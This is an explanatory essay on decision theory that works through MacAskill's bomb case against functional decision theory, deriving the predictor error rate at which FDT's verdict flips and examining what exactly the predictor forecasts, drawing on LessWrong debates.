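# Predictor error rates and doubting the setup in bomb-type decision problems

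## What is the bomb case, and why does functional decision theory take the bomb?

The bomb case is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. The philosopher William MacAskill set it out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post criticises functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent sees a bomb in one of two boxes and can avoid it for $100, but an agent who follows FDT takes the box with the bomb. MacAskill considers this one of the problems that are fatal to the theory in its current form. Many defenders of FDT accept this choice and deny that it is absurd. Their defence relies heavily on the fact that the predictor who placed the bomb is wrong only once in a trillion trillion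 predictions.

Most of the argument has taken place in forum posts and comment threads, and it continues. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) restates the bomb case and proposes that FDT's odd recommendations are easier to accept as a kind of cooperation with one's past self. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) sketches a variant of FDT meant to avoid MacAskill's criticisms.

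### The case

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb. If the agent takes Left, the bomb will go off and the agent will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to see which box it would take. If it took Right, she put a bomb in Left; otherwise she put nothing there. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She also left a note in which she explains that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the only person left in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that no other agent will ever turn up and that nobody has predicted any of the agent's later choices.

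MacAskill chose the details to close off easy answers. The boxes are open, so the agent is not guessing at what they hold. The predictor is dead, so nothing the agent does now can influence her. Nobody else exists, so the agent has no reputation to protect and no future blackmailer to discourage. The simulation is there for the sake of FDT, which needs a particular kind of link between the agent's choice and the prediction. (MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw in its own Left box. The FDT verdict assumes that it saw a bomb.)

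### Three theories of choice

Under causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and FDT, an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The theories differ in which probabilities the agent uses.

A CDT agent judges an act by its probable effects and holds fixed everything the act cannot causally affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes outcomes in this theory as depending on options causally, not merely evidentially. An EDT agent uses the probabilities that would be right after learning that the act had taken place, so it picks the act that would be the best news. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function that other people or machines may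 also be computing, and asks, in the words of Yudkowsky and Soares, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?"

The first example in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) defects, because she cannot affect her twin's choice and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) cooperates, because her twin will reach whatever conclusion she does, and each gets $1,000,000. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also cooperates,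 because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein use the same kind of case to argue that CDT agents ignore a connection that matters to the decision.

When they can see the bomb in Left, CDT and EDT agents both pay $100 to take Right. The CDT agent does so because taking Left would cause it to burn, and the EDT agent because learning that it had taken Left would be terrible news. Explaining why an FDT agent takes Left requires two more ideas, policy and dependence.

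### Policy and dependence

LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. If Bob then steals something small, going after him would do Alice more harm than good, so she lets it go if she considers only that one decision. But Bob knows Alice, and he will steal if she is the sort of person who lets it go. If she goes after thieves, he probably won't steal from her, and she will hardly ever have to go after anyone.

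"Go after Bob if he steals" is a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation she might observe. A policy can be good even if it requires her to act against her own interests in one of those situations, provided that having the policy makes that situation rare. Alice's revenge would come after Bob's theft and so cannot cause it, but his behaviour still depends on her policy because he has a fairly accurate mental model of her. If she had been disposed to act differently, he would have made a different prediction.

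Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on it, even if they are far apart and neither affects the other. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, because buying a green one in place of the first would not have changed the colour of the second. Errors, such as a cosmic ray striking a circuit or a slight flaw in a predictor's model, weaken the dependence without eliminating it. In the bomb case, the failure rate is how often the prediction differs from the choice.

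This kind of dependence is also the least developed part of the theory. Asking what would follow if a function gave a different output means supposing something mathematically impossible, like a different sum for 6288 + 1048, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory general account of how to reason from such suppositions. MacAskill strongly criticizes this gap elsewhere in his post. It matters less for the bomb case, where the predictor ran a simulation and the intended dependence is about as clear as it could be.

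### Why the agent takes Left

Leaving aside agents who use a chance device to decide, every agent is either a Left-taker, who would take Left on seeing a bomb there, or a Right-taker, who would take Right.

If the agent takes Left, the predictor's simulation almost certainly took Left too, because it ran the same decision procedure. The predictor then put no bomb there, and the agent keeps the $100. The agent burns only if the predictor erred. If the agent takes Right, the simulation almost certainly took Right, so the bomb is in Left and the agent pays $100 to avoid it. The FDT agent therefore compares a near-certain loss of $100 with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. If burning is bad but not unboundedly bad, a chance that small can matter less than $100, and MacAskill grants that FDT then prescribes Left.

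Nearly everyone's first reaction is that the agent has left out the most important fact, that the bomb is sitting there in plain sight. The omission is deliberate, and it shows in the formulas. Write V for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed and a for the act. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, slightly simplified, each agent picks the a that maximises one of these expectations:

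- EDT: E(V | observation = x, act = a)
- CDT: E(V | observation = x, do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

The "do" marks an intervention, in which the agent sets a variable by hand and recalculates only what depends on it. In the EDT and CDT lines, the observation is to the right of the bar, so it rules out every world in which the agent saw something else. In the FDT line, the observation is inside the function, and the agent uses it only to identify which output the agent is choosing, the one the procedure gives on seeing x. The sum therefore still includes worlds in which the agent would have seen something else.

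They stay in because what the agent sees may depend on what the agent would do on seeing it. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who finds both full gains $1,000 by taking both, and CDT and EDT agents do so. But the predictor can foresee this, so such agents usually find B empty. Before the agent sees the boxes, and assuming that anyone who finds B empty takes both, the policy of leaving A behind is worth $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for the policy of taking both. FDT agents leave A behind even when they can see that B is full.

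Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, is named for this feature. It goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior probabilities, those it held before observing anything, and then follows that policy in whatever situation arises. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. In the bomb case the two theories recommend the same choice, and defenders often argue in terms of UDT because its standard of success is easier to state.

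MacAskill objects that judging by the prior means refusing to learn from evidence. In his example, someone used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, has since tasted both, and now knows they prefer hummus. He argues that, by the prior, they should still order avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied in the thread under the post that this confuses an act with a policy. Even by the prior, "order whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "order avocado regardless". In cases like this one, choosing the best policy and updating on the evidence lead to the same order. They lead to different choices only when the evidence depends on the policy, which it doesn't here because nobody filled the sandwiches based on a prediction of the order.

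Demski defends taking Left in the same way. The problem description already includes the odds, and by those odds someone who takes Left almost always does better than someone who takes Right. Demski compares a person who objects that the bomb is now in view to a gambler who took a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in their favour, lost, and now calls the bet irrational.

### MacAskill's objection

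MacAskill's reply is that the agent is no longer betting. He states a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who has no uncertainty about the state of the world, or about what each act would yield, should choose the act that yields the most. Expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty, and here, he argues, none is left to handle. The agent knows that Left means burning to death and that Right means losing $100, and the FDT agent picks Left. MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must satisfy the principle, and he finds this verdict much less plausible than even the worst verdicts of CDT or EDT. (He also has an answer for readers who doubt that anyone could be fully certain of such things.)

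Several commenters replied that Guaranteed Payoffs gives the wrong answer in other problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if she believes their promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the agent is certain of both outcomes, and keeping the money is better than paying. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore rules out paying, so an agent who can foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay and probably dies in the desert. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay must reject the principle as a general rule. This objection is fair, but taking the bomb is still hard to accept. The hitchhiker pays for a rescue that happened, while the agent who burns gets nothing in exchange, because the benefit of being someone who takes Left went to agents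 who found the box empty.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who had refereed the FDT paper for a journal, made a similar complaint before MacAskill did. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts who will pay extremely reliably, but not infallibly. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz answers, "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He adds that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts, which seems right. The two sides disagree about whether to assess a choice from the agent's current situation or from before the agent saw anything.

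FDT agents do not refuse blackmail at any price, however. In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares work through, paying costs $1,000 and refusing, once the threat has arrived, costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.09%, the policy of refusing loses $900 on average. That is less than $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At 0.11% refusing would lose $1,100, and the agent pays. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusing would then lose only $110.)

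The verdict in the bomb case depends on the error rate in the same way. Burning to death is far worse than losing $1,000,000, so the rate has to be far smaller before an FDT agent takes Left, and how small depends on how bad burning is. MacAskill's figure, one in a trillion trillion, seems small enough on almost any estimate of that. But at that rate, an agent who takes Left is extraordinarily unlikely to find a bomb there. One commenter under his post wrote, "It is more probable that you are misinformed about the predictor." An agent who appears to have just seen such an error may have better reason to doubt the figure than to act on it.

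## At what error rate does the verdict change?

An FDT agent takes Left because its chance of burning is so small, so at some higher error rate it must start paying the $100 to take Right. That rate depends on what the predictor forecasts. Assume, as the FDT verdict does, that she forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and let ε be the probability that her forecast is wrong. Assume too that she errs equally often about Left-takers and Right-takers, and that any agent who finds Left empty takes it, since it is then free and safe.

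### The expected losses

Let C be the fee for taking Right, $100, and let D be the loss from burning to death, expressed in dollars.

With probability 1 − ε, the predictor correctly forecasts that a Left-taker would take Left. She leaves the box empty, and the agent takes it and loses nothing. With probability ε, she wrongly forecasts Right and plants a bomb. The agent takes Left anyway and loses D. A Left-taker's expected loss is therefore

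(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × D = εD.

With probability 1 − ε, the predictor correctly forecasts that a Right-taker would take Right. She plants the bomb, and the agent pays C to avoid it. With probability ε, she wrongly forecasts Left and leaves the box empty, and the agent takes it for nothing. A Right-taker's expected loss is

(1 − ε) × C + ε × 0 = (1 − ε)C.

Being a Left-taker is better when εD < (1 − ε)C. Adding εC to both sides gives ε(C + D) < C, and so

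ε < C / (C + D).

Since burning is far worse than losing $100, C + D is almost equal to D, and the threshold is close to C/D. A commenter on Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a LessWrong reply to MacAskill, gave roughly the same condition, that the failure rate has to be below the ratio of the two disutilities.

The predictor may err at different rates about the two kinds of agent. Let ε_L be the rate at which she mistakes Left-takers for Right-takers, and ε_R the rate at which she mistakes Right-takers for Left-takers. Left is then better when ε_L × D < (1 − ε_R) × C. As long as ε_R is small, the right-hand side is about $100, so of the two error rates, only ε_L matters much.

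If burning is as bad as losing $10 million, the FDT agent's choice changes at an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. If the predictor errs once in a million times, a Left-taker loses $10 on average and a Right-taker loses almost exactly $100, so the agent takes Left. If the predictor errs once in 10,000 times, a Left-taker loses $1,000 on average and a Right-taker loses $99.99, so the agent takes Right.

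The table below gives the threshold for several values of D. One of them, $14.2 million, is the current official US figure for the value of a statistical life. The web page for the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists it for analyses with a base year of 2025.

| Loss from burning (D) | Error rate at which the verdict flips | Left-taker's expected loss at ε = 10⁻²⁴ |
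|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about 1 in 10,000 | $10⁻¹⁸ |
| $10 million | about 1 in 100,000 | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| $14.2 million (official US figure) | about 1 in 142,000 | $1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| $1 billion | about 1 in 10 million | $10⁻¹⁵ |
| $10 trillion | about 1 in 100 billion | $10⁻¹¹ |
| $10²⁶ | about 1 in 10²⁴ | $100 |

At MacAskill's error rate of one in a trillion trillion (10⁻²⁴), an FDT agent pays only if burning is worse than losing about $10²⁶, which is more than the world economy at its present size would produce in hundreds of billions of years. Heighn said in the thread that Left would still be the better choice for someone who valued their life at $10 trillion. The table supports this, since $10 trillion is far below the threshold.

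### How bad is burning to death?

The thresholds are only as reliable as the values of D, and the official figure was made for another purpose, to help a government department compare the cost of, say, a safer road with the deaths it would prevent. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains the method with an example. If someone would pay $1,000 to lower their annual risk of death by one in 10,000, their value of a statistical life is $10 million. The department based its estimates on studies comparing wages in riskier and safer jobs. It stresses that the result values small reductions in risk, not life as such.

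An agent who takes Left when it contains a bomb faces a 100% risk of death. The Department of Transportation assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk, but warns that this assumption fails once the payments take up a large part of someone's income, so it advises against using a constant value for much larger risks. It also uses the same value for every kind of risk, so the figure includes nothing extra for burning slowly. The agent in the bomb case is also the last person in the universe, so an agent who cares whether intelligent life continues has a further reason to set D high.

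The mismatch between a small risk and a certain death matters less for FDT than it may seem, because the FDT calculation always multiplies D by ε. In that calculation, the agent weighs a small fee against a tiny chance of death. The official figure comes from similar trades, although with risks vastly larger than 10⁻²⁴. Most people would refuse any sum of money to be burned to death tomorrow, but this doesn't show that their D is infinite, because they couldn't use the money afterwards. MacAskill's objection that the agent is no longer betting still stands, but it applies to FDT's way of evaluating the choice, whatever the value of D.

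The pain is easier to allow for. If burning slowly is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary death, D rises to $14.2 billion and the threshold falls to about 1 in 142 million, which is still about seven quadrillion times the error rate in MacAskill's example.

A smaller difficulty is that the $100 fee may mean nothing to the last person alive. One participant in the 2021 thread asked what that person would be using money for. If $100 is worth nothing to the agent, C is zero, the threshold is zero, and an FDT agent takes Right at any positive error rate. The case only works if paying is a real loss, so "$100" is best read as a modest harm that is as bad for the last person alive as losing $100 is for someone now.

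### If the loss is infinite

Said Achmiz, who argued for Right in the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, asked why one would value one's life finitely in this case, or ever. If D is infinite, εD is infinite for every positive ε, while a Right-taker loses at most $100. An FDT agent then takes Right at any error rate above zero, even one in a trillion trillion. Left is still better only if the predictor never errs, because a Left-taker then never meets a bomb. Heighn accepted this. The bomb case is therefore no objection to FDT for anyone whose D is infinite, since FDT, CDT and EDT agents would all pay the $100.

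But if D is infinite, Right has an infinite expected loss too. An agent who takes Right survives, and so always has some chance of dying in a fire later. Any such chance, however small, multiplied by an infinite loss is still infinite. The same is true of every other act open to the agent, so expected utility can no longer rank them, which is why Heighn called decision-making on that basis pointless.

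Comparing acts first on their probability of burning, and on money only to break ties, would repair the ranking and put Right first again in the bomb case. But two acts hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so money would hardly ever count. The agent would have to give up everything it owned for the slightest reduction in its risk of burning, which nobody does. The Department of Transportation uses a one-in-10,000 annual chance of dying in a car crash as its example of an ordinary low risk. Spread evenly over the year, that risk reaches 10⁻²⁴ in about a third of a trillionth of a second.

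Achmiz's view of gambles fits a finite D better than an infinite one. If the boxes stayed closed until after the choice, and Left turned out to hold a bomb once in a trillion trillion times, Achmiz would find it "perfectly reasonable" to take Left, which would be a smaller risk than people accept when they cross the street. Taking Left would be unreasonable if D were infinite. So Achmiz's objection must be to taking Left after seeing the bomb.

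Other readers may be reacting to the mention of burning. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* imagined a button that pays whoever presses it $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter expected most people not to press it, and blamed a general bias about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. That example has no predictor, so refusing to press the button can't be evidence against FDT. Replacing the bomb with a milder penalty would remove most of this distraction. With a $1,000 fine, for instance, the threshold is 1 in 11.

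### An estimate of 1 in 100,000

Another commenter in the 2021 thread valued a life at $1 million and was indifferent between Left and Right at an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. The table gives 1 in 10,000 for the same value of D. The difference comes from an extra factor of 1/10 in the commenter's calculation.

The commenter starts from an agent who sees the bomb and cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, choosing Left does no harm and saves the real agent $100. If it is the real agent, choosing Left kills it. The commenter then has to guess how likely the predictor was to simulate this particular scene, with a bomb in Left and a note about having predicted Right. The guess is somewhere between 10% and 100%, and the calculation uses the low end. Writing the error rate as 1/Y, the commenter is indifferent when

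1/10 × $100 = 1/Y × $1,000,000,

which gives Y = 100,000.

The derivation of C/(C + D) has no such factor because it assumes that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. If q is the probability that she considered that situation, Left is better when ε is below roughly qC/D. This threshold is the commenter's 1 in 100,000 when q is 1/10 and the table's 1 in 10,000 when q is 1. The two figures are consistent, but the commenter's is rougher because the threshold is proportional to q and nothing in the case supports 10% over any other value.

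The commenter also ran the calculation in the other direction. With the error rate fixed at 10⁻²⁴, the fee would have to fall to $10⁻¹⁷ before taking Left stopped being worthwhile. Here the commenter's intuitions no longer matched the sums: they would probably refuse to risk anything serious once the saving was down to about a tenth of a cent. They were more comfortable with the result for the error rate. If the predictor were wrong once in 100,000 times they would be more careful with their life, and if she were wrong once in ten they would change their choice. (They also said that they value their life at more than $1 million, which would lower the threshold.)

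### Theories without a threshold

Once they have seen the bomb, CDT and EDT agents choose in the same way at every error rate. An EDT agent asks how much it should expect to lose given that it sees a bomb in Left and takes Left. The probability that Left holds a bomb, given that the agent sees one there, is 1. The expected loss from taking Left is therefore D and the expected loss from taking Right is C, and ε appears in neither. A CDT agent gets the same two numbers, because the bomb is already in place and nothing it does now will move it. Both agents take Right as long as burning is worse than losing $100, whether the predictor errs once in three times or once in a trillion trillion. (At an error rate of exactly zero the EDT calculation breaks down, because it would condition on an event with probability zero.)

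For these agents, the error rate helps explain how they came to face a bomb but has no bearing on what to do about it. The critical essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) likewise holds that the case may be rare, but that its rarity "doesn't matter" to an agent already in it.

An EDT agent has a threshold only when the boxes are closed. If the predictor forecasts the choice the agent makes without looking, taking Left has an expected loss of εD and taking Right costs C for certain, so the agent takes Left when ε is below C/D. A CDT agent with closed boxes instead compares C with D times the probability that Left already contains a bomb, and it does not treat its own choice as evidence about that probability.

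EDT also has a threshold in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, which has the same sums as the transparent one but keeps box B closed. The $1,000,000 is in B if the predictor expected the agent to take only B. Let a be the probability that her prediction is right. To an EDT agent the two options are worth:

- taking only B: a × $1,000,000
- taking both: (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking only B is better when (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so a must be above 50.05%. A predictor who is wrong 49.9% of the time is good enough. A commenter in the 2021 thread said that FDT agents need a dependence of only 0.1% to leave A behind, which follows from the same arithmetic. A choice that raises the chance of the million by 0.1 percentage points adds $1,000 to the expected winnings, which is exactly what the agent gives up by leaving A.

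In Newcomb's problem, even a barely competent predictor makes one-boxing worthwhile, because the agent gives up only the small sum and gets the large one if the prediction is correct. In the bomb case, an agent who takes Left saves only $100 if the prediction is correct and dies if it is wrong, so the predictor has to be extremely reliable before Left is worthwhile. Newcomb's problem also requires a more accurate predictor if the two sums are closer together. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a version with $2,000 in place of the million, in which an EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time.

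MacAskill remarks that the predictor in a Newcomb problem need only be better than chance. This is true if the prize is large enough compared with the $1,000.

In the version with transparent boxes, EDT has no threshold once the agent sees that both boxes are full, just as it has none once the agent sees the bomb. An FDT agent takes only B if the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time, assuming, as before, that anyone who finds B empty takes both boxes.

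### Is a sudden switch implausible?

If D is $1 million, an FDT agent takes the box with the bomb when the predictor's error rate is 1 in 11,000 and pays $100 when it is 1 in 9,000. It may seem absurd that such a small difference in error rate determines whether the agent burns to death.

The objection about "implausible discontinuities" in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* concerns the predictor's physical makeup, not her error rate. MacAskill imagines a physical process, such as a brain lesion, that makes people more likely to take only box B and also leads to money being in it. FDT agents treat this as a mere statistical regularity and take both boxes. He then imagines the process gradually becoming more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a predictor. At some point FDT agents must start taking only B, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could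 make that difference.

Several commenters answered that any rule for picking the best option will switch somewhere. Vaniver gave the example of someone choosing between two hotels. If the price of one changes by imperceptible steps, the person will at some point abruptly switch to the other. Likewise, someone deciding whether to insure against an event will at some point switch to buying as the event becomes more probable. Abram Demski added that CDT agents also switch this way. If a coin determines which of two causal structures an agent is in, a slight change in the coin's bias can change what CDT recommends.

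This seems right as an answer to worries about the error rate. Near the threshold, switching between the two policies makes little difference to the expected loss. With D at $1 million, both policies lose $99.99 on average at the threshold. If the error rate then rises by 1% of its value, a Left-taker loses about $1 more on average than a Right-taker.

The hotel comparison is a weaker answer to MacAskill's complaint. The value of staying at the hotel changes smoothly with its price, but if dependence is either present or absent, the value of leaving A behind jumps at some point as the process becomes more like a predictor. Leaving A behind costs the agent $1,000 at one step and brings in nearly $1,000,000 at the next. Heighn replied that FDT agents care only whether there is dependence, not how much the process resembles an agent. This corrects MacAskill's description of the theory but leaves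 open where in the sequence dependence begins.

Demski answered that dependence can be partial. MacAskill had suggested a predictor who relies on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Demski supposed that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this helps explain why a particular Scottish agent takes both boxes. If that agent's reasoning had led to taking only B, perhaps those 10% would have taken only B too, which might have shifted the prediction slightly. If dependence can increase gradually like this, so can the value of leaving A behind, and the comparison with hotel prices works. But this requires a way to measure partial dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to do that.

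In the bomb case, dependence is fairly clear, so there is less reason to worry about such a jump. Before the boxes are open, a Left-taker's average cost is about $91 at an error rate of 1 in 11,000 and about $111 at 1 in 9,000, so the stakes are close. A critic who judges the choice after the bomb is in view will object to taking Left as strongly at an error rate of one in a trillion trillion as at 1 in 11,000.

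## What exactly is the predictor predicting?

The threshold of C / (C + D) holds only if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and MacAskill never says that she does. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* she predicted "whether you would choose Left or Right", which leaves open what the simulated agent had in front of it and which kind of prediction the failure rate covers. On some ways of filling this in, an FDT agent takes Right however rarely the predictor errs. (CDT and EDT agents take Right on all of them, so the details matter only for FDT and its relatives.)

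### What did the simulated agent see?

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box and no note. Taking an empty Left is free and safe, so the simulated agent takes it, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. The predictor plants a bomb only if the simulation malfunctions and takes Right, which happens with probability ε. A Left-taker and a Right-taker both take Left when it is empty, so the predictor makes the same prediction about both, and each finds a bomb with probability ε.

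The Left-taker's expected loss is then εD and the Right-taker's is εC. Burning is worse than paying $100, so Right is better at every error rate above zero. If burning is as bad as losing $1 million and ε is 10⁻²⁴, the Left-taker loses $10⁻¹⁸ on average and the Right-taker loses $10⁻²². The agent gains nothing here from being willing to take the bomb, because that willingness doesn't make the bomb less likely to be in the box.

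A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argued that whether MacAskill has a counterexample to UDT depends on what the predictor's simulation sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, an agent who does see one must be in the rare case where the predictor made a mistake. UDT then recommends taking Right, which is also the intuitive choice, so MacAskill has no counterexample. He has one only if the simulation sees a bomb too, and in that case the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation.

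Another commenter in that thread thought the case "a bit underdefined" because the predictor both predicts the agent's action and tells the agent her prediction. The commenter would take Left if she had simulated how the agent responds to a prediction of Right, but would take Right if she hadn't and the agent simply knows that she predicted Right. The commenter compared this to a hitchhiker who wakes up and considers whether to pay only after the driver has decided on the rescue.

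In the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a critic of FDT argued that the agent should take Right whatever the simulation saw. If the simulation saw something other than a bomb, the agent is in a different situation and is free to take Right. If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent is in a very improbable world, but that doesn't change what it should do there. The first claim is correct, and FDT agrees with it. The second assumes, as CDT and EDT do, that only the world the agent has observed matters. Heighn replied that an agent whose procedure takes Left makes the predictor forecast Left.

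If a Left-taker almost never meets a bomb, some readers may doubt that there is any response to forecast. A participant in the same thread compared the agent to a computer function that takes an observation and returns a decision. The function has a definite output for "green sky" even if the sky never turns green and nobody runs the function on that input. Said Achmiz answered that a function nobody calls returns nothing.

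Achmiz's answer doesn't help with the bomb case, because a predictor who simulates the agent seeing a bomb does call the function. Even without a simulation, people forecast responses of this kind all the time, as Bob does when he decides not to steal from Alice.

### When did she write the note?

The agent reads the note before choosing, so it matters whether the simulated agent had read it too. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argued that if the predictor ran the simulation first and wrote the note afterwards, the prediction doesn't depend on how the agent responds to the note. The agent and the simulation may run the same algorithm, but their outputs can differ if they receive different inputs.

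Heighn disagreed, arguing that the note doesn't influence an FDT agent, so the agent takes Left with or without it. That may be true of a particular agent, but it doesn't create the dependence that FDT requires. An agent can give the same answer to two questions and still be able to change one answer without changing the other. An FDT agent that has read the note is choosing how to respond to it. If the simulation never saw a note, the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent chose after reading it.

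The participant who raised the problem thought that even a one-in-a-million chance of a late note justified taking Right. That claim is too strong for MacAskill's case. Let p be the probability that the note was late, so that the simulated agent saw an empty Left and no note, and suppose it otherwise saw both the bomb and the note. The agent takes Left when Left is empty, so if the note was late it seldom finds a bomb, whatever it would do if it found one. A Left-taker's expected loss is still εD. A Right-taker's is about (1 − p)C, because it has to pay only if the simulation included the bomb. With D at $1 million and ε at 10⁻²⁴, Left remains better unless 1 − p is below about 10⁻²⁰. A small chance of a late note makes almost no difference, and even with a 99% chance the Right-taker loses $1 on average, far more than the Left-taker.

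The participant's figure makes sense if the agent would take Right without a note, perhaps to play safe because the boxes were closed. In that case, the predictor plants a bomb nearly every time she simulates the agent without a note, and a Left-taker burns with a probability of about p. If D is $100 million and p is one in a million, a Left-taker loses $100 on average, which equals the fee. The participant later withdrew the argument because it was based on a misreading of the case.

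*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* reaches a more general conclusion about the note by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. A "straight" predictor foresees what will happen and does nothing visible about it before the agent chooses, as in Newcomb's problem with a closed box. A "counterfactual" predictor works out what the agent would do in a situation that may never occur.

Only a counterfactual predictor can leave an informative note. For the simulated agent to see exactly what the real agent will see, the predictor has to write the note before she runs the simulation. But she decides whether to place the bomb after the simulation, so she can't say in the note whether there is one. She can avoid this problem by simulating the agent with a note and a bomb, then leaving both if it takes Right and neither if it takes Left. A Left-taker then normally finds no bomb and no note. The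 bomb is also in plain view, so the same reasoning applies to it, and the open boxes would require a counterfactual predictor even if there were no note.

The post gives an example of someone with a reason to predict in this way. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it, but gets only wasted work, bad publicity and attention from the police if the company refuses. So the criminal first works out whether the company would pay if attacked. As in the blackmail cases, a company that never pays seldom faces an attack, but loses its data if the criminal misjudges it. (The post's own summary of the bomb case at one point has the predictor plant the bomb when she expects Left, which must be a slip.)

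### A forecast of the response or of the choice

*How to formalize predictors*, a forum post, avoids the ambiguity by using information sets. In game theory, an information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart when choosing. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor samples the player's decision at the information set "seeing both boxes filled". The equivalent in the bomb case is "seeing a bomb in Left", so a predictor who samples there forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb.

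MacAskill's wording more naturally suggests that the predictor forecasts which box the agent will actually take. This reading also makes a failure rate easier to understand, since anyone can compare the prediction with the box taken. But the agent may decide after looking in Left, and what is in Left depends on the prediction. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* complained that this is circular, because the predictor must already know what the agent will choose in order to know whether the agent will see the note.

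The circle doesn't always cause trouble. If the predictor says Right, the agent finds a bomb, and her prediction comes true if the agent takes Right on seeing one. If she says Left, the agent finds Left empty, and her prediction comes true if it takes an empty Left. How many predictions can come true therefore depends on the agent's policy:

- An agent that always takes Left makes only "Left" come true.
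- An agent that always takes Right makes only "Right" come true.
- An agent that takes Right if there is a bomb and Left if there is none makes either prediction come true.
- An agent that takes Left if there is a bomb and Right if there is none defies both.

When either prediction would come true, accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor makes. Let q be the probability, before the agent sees the boxes, that the predictor predicts Right and plants the bomb. The table gives the expected loss of each policy under the two kinds of forecast.

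| What the agent does | Loss if she forecasts the response to a bomb | Loss if she forecasts the box taken |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes Left | εD | εD |
| Takes Right if there is a bomb, Left if there is none | (1 − ε)C | qC |
| Always takes Right | C | C |
| Takes Left if there is a bomb, Right if there is none | εD + (1 − ε)C | An error rate of ε is impossible, because every prediction fails |

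The two columns differ for the agent that takes Right only if there is a bomb. If the predictor forecasts how it would respond to a bomb, she almost always predicts "Right" and plants one, so the agent pays $100. If she forecasts which box it will take, she can be correct in two ways. She plants a bomb and the agent takes Right, or she plants no bomb and it takes Left. The agent pays the $100 only in the first case.

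Always taking Left is therefore better than taking Right only if there is a bomb when

εD < qC.

If q is 1, this gives a threshold of C/D, almost the same as before. If q is ½, the threshold halves, so with D at $1 million it falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

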